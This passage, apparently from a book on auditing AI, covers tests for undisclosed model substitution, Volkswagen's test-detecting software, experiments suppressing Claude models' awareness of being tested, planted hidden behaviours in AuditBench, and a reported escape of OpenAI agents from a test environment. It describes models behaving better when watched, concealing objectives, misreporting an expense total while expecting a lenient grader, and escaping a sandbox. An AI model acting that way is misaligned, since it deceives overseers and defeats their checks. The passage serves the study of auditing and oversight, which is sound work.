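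distance = 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75.

The tester then uses a permutation test, as in the experiments on Google's ads. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two labelled sets of four. Only the real division and the same division with its labels swapped give a distance of at least 1.75, so p = 2/70, or about 0.03.

This distance can miss some differences because it treats each word position separately. Suppose one model answers "very cold" half the time and "quite warm" the other half, while another answers "very warm" and "quite cold" equally often. Each word is equally common in its position for both models, so the true distance between them is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the measure anyway because it detects common alterations from few samples.

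In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected every swap to a different model, except between some members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

### Eleven of 31 services differed

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services through which nine companies offered versions of four Llama models. They counted a service as different only if its answers differed both from those of Meta's full-precision weights and from those of a commonly accepted 16-bit version. Eleven services (35%) met this criterion. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

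Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most services flagged. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of the smaller Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated OpenAI model. Only two of the nine companies, Fireworks AI and Together.ai, disclosed optimisations that would alter the answers. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that he did not share the work with the company before publication.)

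The result shows that some services differed from the model they advertised, but not that anyone had secretly replaced the model. A software error or a wrong setting could have the same effect. For example, Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference answers, but this might only be because it used a lower temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

Some companies now disclose quantisation. 蕃新聞 reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, lets those providers use quantised weights unless the customer switches the option off. A customer who never opens the settings could still be unknowingly comparing two versions of a model.

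### When a substitution escapes detection

Cai and colleagues studied how a dishonest provider could defeat tests for undisclosed model changes. Quantising the model may be enough. A classifier that guesses which of two models wrote a text was about 98% accurate when the models were unrelated, but 48% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing, when one was a quantised version of the other. Exam scores didn't help much either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

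The equality test also did badly on smaller models, detecting quantisation less than 20% of the time even when the provider had quantised every answer. This is far below the median of 77.4%. That median covers a wider range of models and alterations, and Cai and colleagues calculated p-values by permutation, which Gao and colleagues warn can make the test less sensitive. Neither difference clearly explains the whole gap.

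A provider can hide further by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. For the larger Llama models, once 20% of the answers came from a quantised version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The formula for the distance explains why. It depends on the squared differences between the two sources' probabilities, so replacing a fifth of the answers leaves only

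0.2² = 0.04,

or 4%, of the original distance. The tester would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A test that requires identical text can fail even honest providers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services, each set to always choose the most probable token, and ran the same models themselves. The services' outputs never exactly matched the researchers' own, probably because of differences in hardware and software, so such a test would have failed every service.

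Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, give a much stronger signal. But the tester needs reference weights and a provider that returns log probabilities, which Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock did not do in March 2025. Secure hardware could instead certify which model is running, and in Cai and colleagues' trial it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. Customers would have to trust the chip maker, and providers would have to agree to install the hardware.

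Testers can't inspect a closed model's weights, but they can check a reseller by comparing its answers with those from the maker's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three "shadow APIs", which resell access to other companies' models. One service's answers, sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, differed from OpenAI's on both a mathematics competition and a set of advanced science questions. The paper cautions that passing would not prove a reseller honest, since the test covers only the questions asked. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a method that also tries to estimate what share of a reseller's answers come from a substitute model. Either method can check the maker itself only by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones.

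### Finding which layer is responsible

A tester who knows that a service's answers have changed still has to work out which part of the service caused the change. One way is to send the same prompt through both the app and the programming interface (API), which developers use to reach a model without most of the app's additions.

Suppose the invented lender offers a chatbot, names the model behind it and publishes the system prompt. A tester describes the same borrower 200 times in each of four set-ups and counts how often the answer recommends one of the lender's own loans.

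| Set-up | Recommends the lender's loan |
|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 20% |
| API, published system prompt | 30% |
| API, published system prompt and the app's search results | 60% |
| App | 70% |

The published prompt adds 10 percentage points and the search results add 30. Something else in the app, perhaps an unpublished instruction or a router, adds the last 10. With 200 runs of each set-up, the two 10-point steps are only slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so the tester should repeat those comparisons before accusing the lender of hiding an instruction. The size of each step may also depend on the order in which the parts are added, because their effects can interact.

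The comparison is valid only if the app and the API are otherwise the same, which they rarely are. The app may add the user's location or earlier conversations, and the same model name may refer to different versions in the app and the API. An app may also hide its temperature setting, and Cai and colleagues point out that a low test score could then come from a high temperature instead of a weaker model. The tester can reduce these problems by using new accounts with no history, matching every setting the provider discloses, and alternating between the app and the API so that an update doesn't affect only one of them.

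In May 2025, a comparison like this could have helped to locate the change to Grok, which xAI later traced to the prompt of its bot on X. A tester could have sent Golbeck's photo and question to the same version of the model without that prompt. If the model had repeatedly given ordinary answers about a dog show, the tester could have ruled out its weights as the sole cause before xAI explained the change. Similar answers from the bot and the API would have been harder to interpret, because a company can apply the same hidden instruction to both.

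## Systems that behave differently under test, and the access a tester needs

Comparing an app with its API can reveal a hidden instruction only if the service treats the tester like any other customer. Most audits depend on a similar condition. If a system detects a test and responds differently, even a well-designed experiment measures behaviour that ordinary users don't encounter.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

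New cars in the United States must pass an emissions test in a laboratory, where they run on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them around California. On laboratory rollers, both Volkswagens met the US limit for nitrogen oxides, 0.07 grams per mile. On the road, the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit.

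The BMW's result made it unlikely that traffic or faulty equipment explained the whole gap, but it did not show what did. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, tested repaired cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after regulators had held back approval of its next diesel models, the company admitted that the cars contained undisclosed software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, the software detected the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The steering wheel's position helped identify a test because a car on rollers can cover miles without anyone turning the wheel.

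The university's researchers had only black-box access to the cars. They would have learned nothing by repeating the laboratory test, but they could choose conditions that the software would not identify as a test. They could not tell from emissions alone whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate design. Establishing that took further tests by regulators and, in the end, the company's admission.

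### Suppressing a language model's awareness of a test

The equivalent of an open road is harder to find for a language model, because the model sees only what the tester gives it, and an invented scenario usually contains clues that it is invented. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the company gave the model 100 scenarios that offered a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence before an audit. The model never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on that suspicion.

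To find out, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested and ran the scenarios again. It first looked for directions in the model's activations that might carry this information. For example, it took the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario". Four directions came from pairs of prompts like this. Ten more came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Anthropic then pushed every activation v away from the chosen direction u:

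new v = v − c·u,

where c sets the strength of the push. (Unlike Karvonen and Marks' method for neutralising race, this moves every activation by the same amount.)

Anthropic counted how often the model took a misaligned action, one that was harmful or dishonest by the company's standards, and compared the result with that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
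|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | from 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but suppressing only some of them led to misaligned actions. The strongest result is statistically borderline. If eight scenarios flip towards misbehaviour and none flip the other way, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.008, but correcting for the 14 directions tested lowers the significance cutoff to about 0.004.

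A control experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic pushed the model equally hard along ten random features from the autoencoder and saw no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was probably not just the result of disturbing the model. The control covers only the ten directions from the autoencoder, because Anthropic did not match the strength of the four from prompts.

Another possible explanation is that a direction combines awareness of testing with ethical concern, so suppressing it weakens both. Anthropic considers this unlikely but can't rule it out. The suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for a model that misbehaves. Anthropic excluded garbled answers but chose the strength of the suppression by trial and error.

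The same scenario suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behavior even when the model doesn't mention it. The unaltered model refused to delete the files without saying anything about a test, but suppressing its representation of testing changed what it did.

An earlier training version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, and in some cases it then behaved worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that awareness of testing explains some of the final model's good behaviour, and that training also improved the model in other ways. This seems a fair reading, although the result for financial crimes adds little to it, because the model rarely mentioned a test there and so there was less awareness to suppress.

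### Later Claude models

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on newer models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness made Opus 4.6 somewhat more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6.

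One reading is that these models would help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. The other is that checking for signs of a test is part of how a model detects misuse, in which case it would run the same check with real users. A tester could help decide between these readings by checking whether the same representation is active when real users attempt misuse. Thezvi notes that, at least by some measures, suppression reduced what Opus 4.6 said about testing without much affecting its unstated awareness. A test that finds no effect may therefore have left most of the awareness in place.

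Testers can also try to remove the clues, but models are getting better at finding them. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models to distinguish records of real use from synthetic copies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the earlier Opus 4.7. The institute used new methods to make the scenarios realistic in its main test of whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research, and the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs. A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily do so unprompted, or act on it. But the institute cannot rule out that it does, and it declined to treat good performance in its tests as representative of real use.

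For Opus 5, Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In one task, the model audited expenses and noticed that two rules overlapped, so adding both charges would count one receipt twice. It wrote that it would note the overlap, then reported the double-counted total without a note. The tool's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. This suggests that a belief about being graded influenced the answer. This evidence is weaker than evidence from suppression, because Anthropic only read the activations and didn't change them, and the activations came from an earlier version of the model.

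When a model recognises a test too easily, the result may not be worth reporting. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 for this reason. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company still underestimates its models' awareness of being tested, and that its automated evaluators may share the tested model's assumptions because most belong to the same family. Outsiders can't settle the question by repeating the suppression test, because it requires access to the model's activations.

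### A game with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how much such access helps by giving auditors a problem with a known answer. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

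Only one team lost, so the difference could partly reflect skill or luck. The winning teams also had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show which of the two an auditor needs. This matters because a company might agree to share only one.

### AuditBench

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to train each behaviour and two to teach the models to deny it, which gave 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each figure below is based on 896 runs,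 16 per model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with a helper writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The tester writes the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

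The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts at once. Without the helper, the agent often left a useful tool unused. For example, it never tried plain-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

The best tools were all black-box, but an ordinary chat window does not offer them. White-box tools helped only with the easiest models, which were trained on documents describing the behaviour and then trained by simple imitation to deny it. They raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. Pushing the model towards honesty backfired, because this often produced confessions to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

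One planted behaviour resembles Volkswagen's software. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. In ordinary chat, the agent rarely discovered this because it had no reason to claim to work there, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

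*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports another way to expose a behaviour without knowing what triggers it, by retraining a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. Nobody has yet compared this method with other tools, and a tester needs permission to retrain the model.

AuditBench does not show that access to weights is useless, because Sheshadri and colleagues mostly tested one tool at a time, whereas an auditor with access to activations could use black-box tools as well. The agent also lacked the training data that the winning teams had in Marks and colleagues' game. Black-box audits tend to find a planted bias more often when the model talks about it readily; *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between the two. On AuditBench's hardest models, which had learned from example conversations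 and been penalised for confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model that had learned by itself to hide something might be even harder to audit.

(The planted-flaw study of clinical models can't settle the matter either. Liu and Yang supplied weights only for two models without planted flaws.)

### Trading access for data and computing power

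Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked whether an auditor with little access could make up for it with more queries or more computing power. They used a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out three audits, and trained it from scratch for each combination of access, queries and computing power.

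The lowest level of access was the system's final answer. The next level added the raw score behind it (for language models, word probabilities), and further levels added the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data was measured by the number of queries or recorded replies, and computing power by the size of the probe. Two of the tasks are scored on how well the probe ranks dishonest cases above honest ones, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

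| Task | Audited models | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, given a large enough probe | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
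| Detect lies | Four language models | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one at most 0.01 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average for group A − average for group B|.

The gap in approval rates between two groups depends only on the model's outputs, so looking inside the model adds little to measuring it. The main difficulty is sampling error. Suppose an auditor checks a lender's approval rates with 50 applications from each group, and the lender approves about half. The standard error of the gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 applications from each group, it is 1 point, whether or not the auditor has seen the lender's code.

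In the manipulation task, the developer received one query but returned the model's response to a similar one that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. With only the final answers, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Internal values help because they reflect the input that the model actually processed, which a single yes or no does not identify. The hidden layer nearest the input added 0.05 to the score even after the probe had seen the others.

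This is the study's clearest support for Casper and colleagues, but it depends on the developer handing over the real internal values from the substituted query. A developer willing to fake answers might also fake these values, although Goyal and colleagues point out that values consistent across many layers are harder to invent than one answer. An auditor who ran the model on her own computer would avoid the problem because nobody could swap her queries, but the study did not test that kind of access.

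Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. With 3,000 replies and no access to the models' hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. More data made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral.

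These scores fell sharply for kinds of lie that were not in the training data. With full access and all the data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, so a regulator who relied on the first figure would be badly overconfident. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the probe did no better than guessing on the two language models that Goyal and colleagues cite. More data often made the probe slightly worse on new kinds of lie, probably because it learned details specific to the original kind.

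The results for fairness and manipulation come from classifiers with five inputs and three small hidden layers, so the exact figures probably won't hold for a real lender's system. Goyal and colleagues also trained their probes on more than 1,000 models for which they knew the right answer, and an auditor examining one company has nothing like that. Another method might do better with the same resources, so a low score does not prove that an audit is impossible. The reasons behind the two results are more likely to apply to a real system than the figures are. An average of outputs needs many outputs, and an auditor who sees only answers can't tell which question produced them.

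### Data with columns missing

Auditors who can't query a system often have to rely on data the company chooses to share. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated what happens when that data is incomplete. They trained one model to predict reoffending and another to predict public health insurance coverage. They measured racial gaps in the models' predictions, first with complete data and then after removing predictors, starting with the least important.

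Missing predictors matter for this measurement only if the company doesn't supply its system's decisions and the auditor has to run the data through the model to get them. Suppose the invented lender's listed postcodes contain everyone in a minority group and nobody else. In both groups, half the applicants earn 60 thousand and half earn 90 thousand, and all have a debt ratio of 20%.

| | Minority approved | Others approved | Gap |
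|---|---|---|---|
| With postcodes | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Postcodes missing, system treats blanks as unlisted | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The auditor would clear the lender because the column that causes the gap is missing. Zaccour and colleagues also found that missing predictors tended to push the estimate towards zero when the true gap was large. With six predictors missing, fewer than 1% of the estimates fell within the range that complete data gave. (They had created these large gaps artificially, by reassigning people between racial groups.) When the gap was small and six predictors were missing, 92% of the estimates for reoffending were still within the range, but only 5% of those for health insurance were. An auditor without a list of the model's inputs may not know that a column is missing.

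Small samples cause errors too. When the true gap was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people made the wrong group look disadvantaged. Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble data on real people, did worse. It consistently hid or shrank the gaps, and one popular generator made treatment look equal whatever the true gap. Zaccour and colleagues advise against using synthetic data for fairness audits.

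A company can publish a table of how many people in each group its system classified correctly and incorrectly, with a little random noise added so that nobody can work out an individual's record. These tables gave accurate estimates of the gaps between groups unless the sample was small or the noise very strong. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used tables of this kind to examine an algorithm for detecting childcare benefits fraud, without access to the system itself. Its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But these tables can't show which factor caused a gap.

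### Trade secrets

Companies resist giving auditors more access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Some also argue that people who know how a system works will game it. The worry about exposure has some basis. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. But companies already sell query access to anyone who pays, so this research also weakens the case for refusing auditors in particular.

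The need for secrecy is a better reason to control where an audit takes place and what the auditor may publish than to refuse access. Zaccour and colleagues point to finance, where audits are routine despite similar risks. Casper and colleagues argue that secure access is feasible and would make a company's claims more credible.

Confidential access can still come with conditions that limit what an audit finds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

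Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate, with a company offering more data if it refuses access to a model's internals. An auditor measuring a fairness gap would lose little by accepting. But if she suspects that the company is altering its answers, having more of them won't help. She would need to see inside the system, run it herself, or test it in a way the company can't recognise, as the researchers did when they tested Volkswagen's cars on the road.
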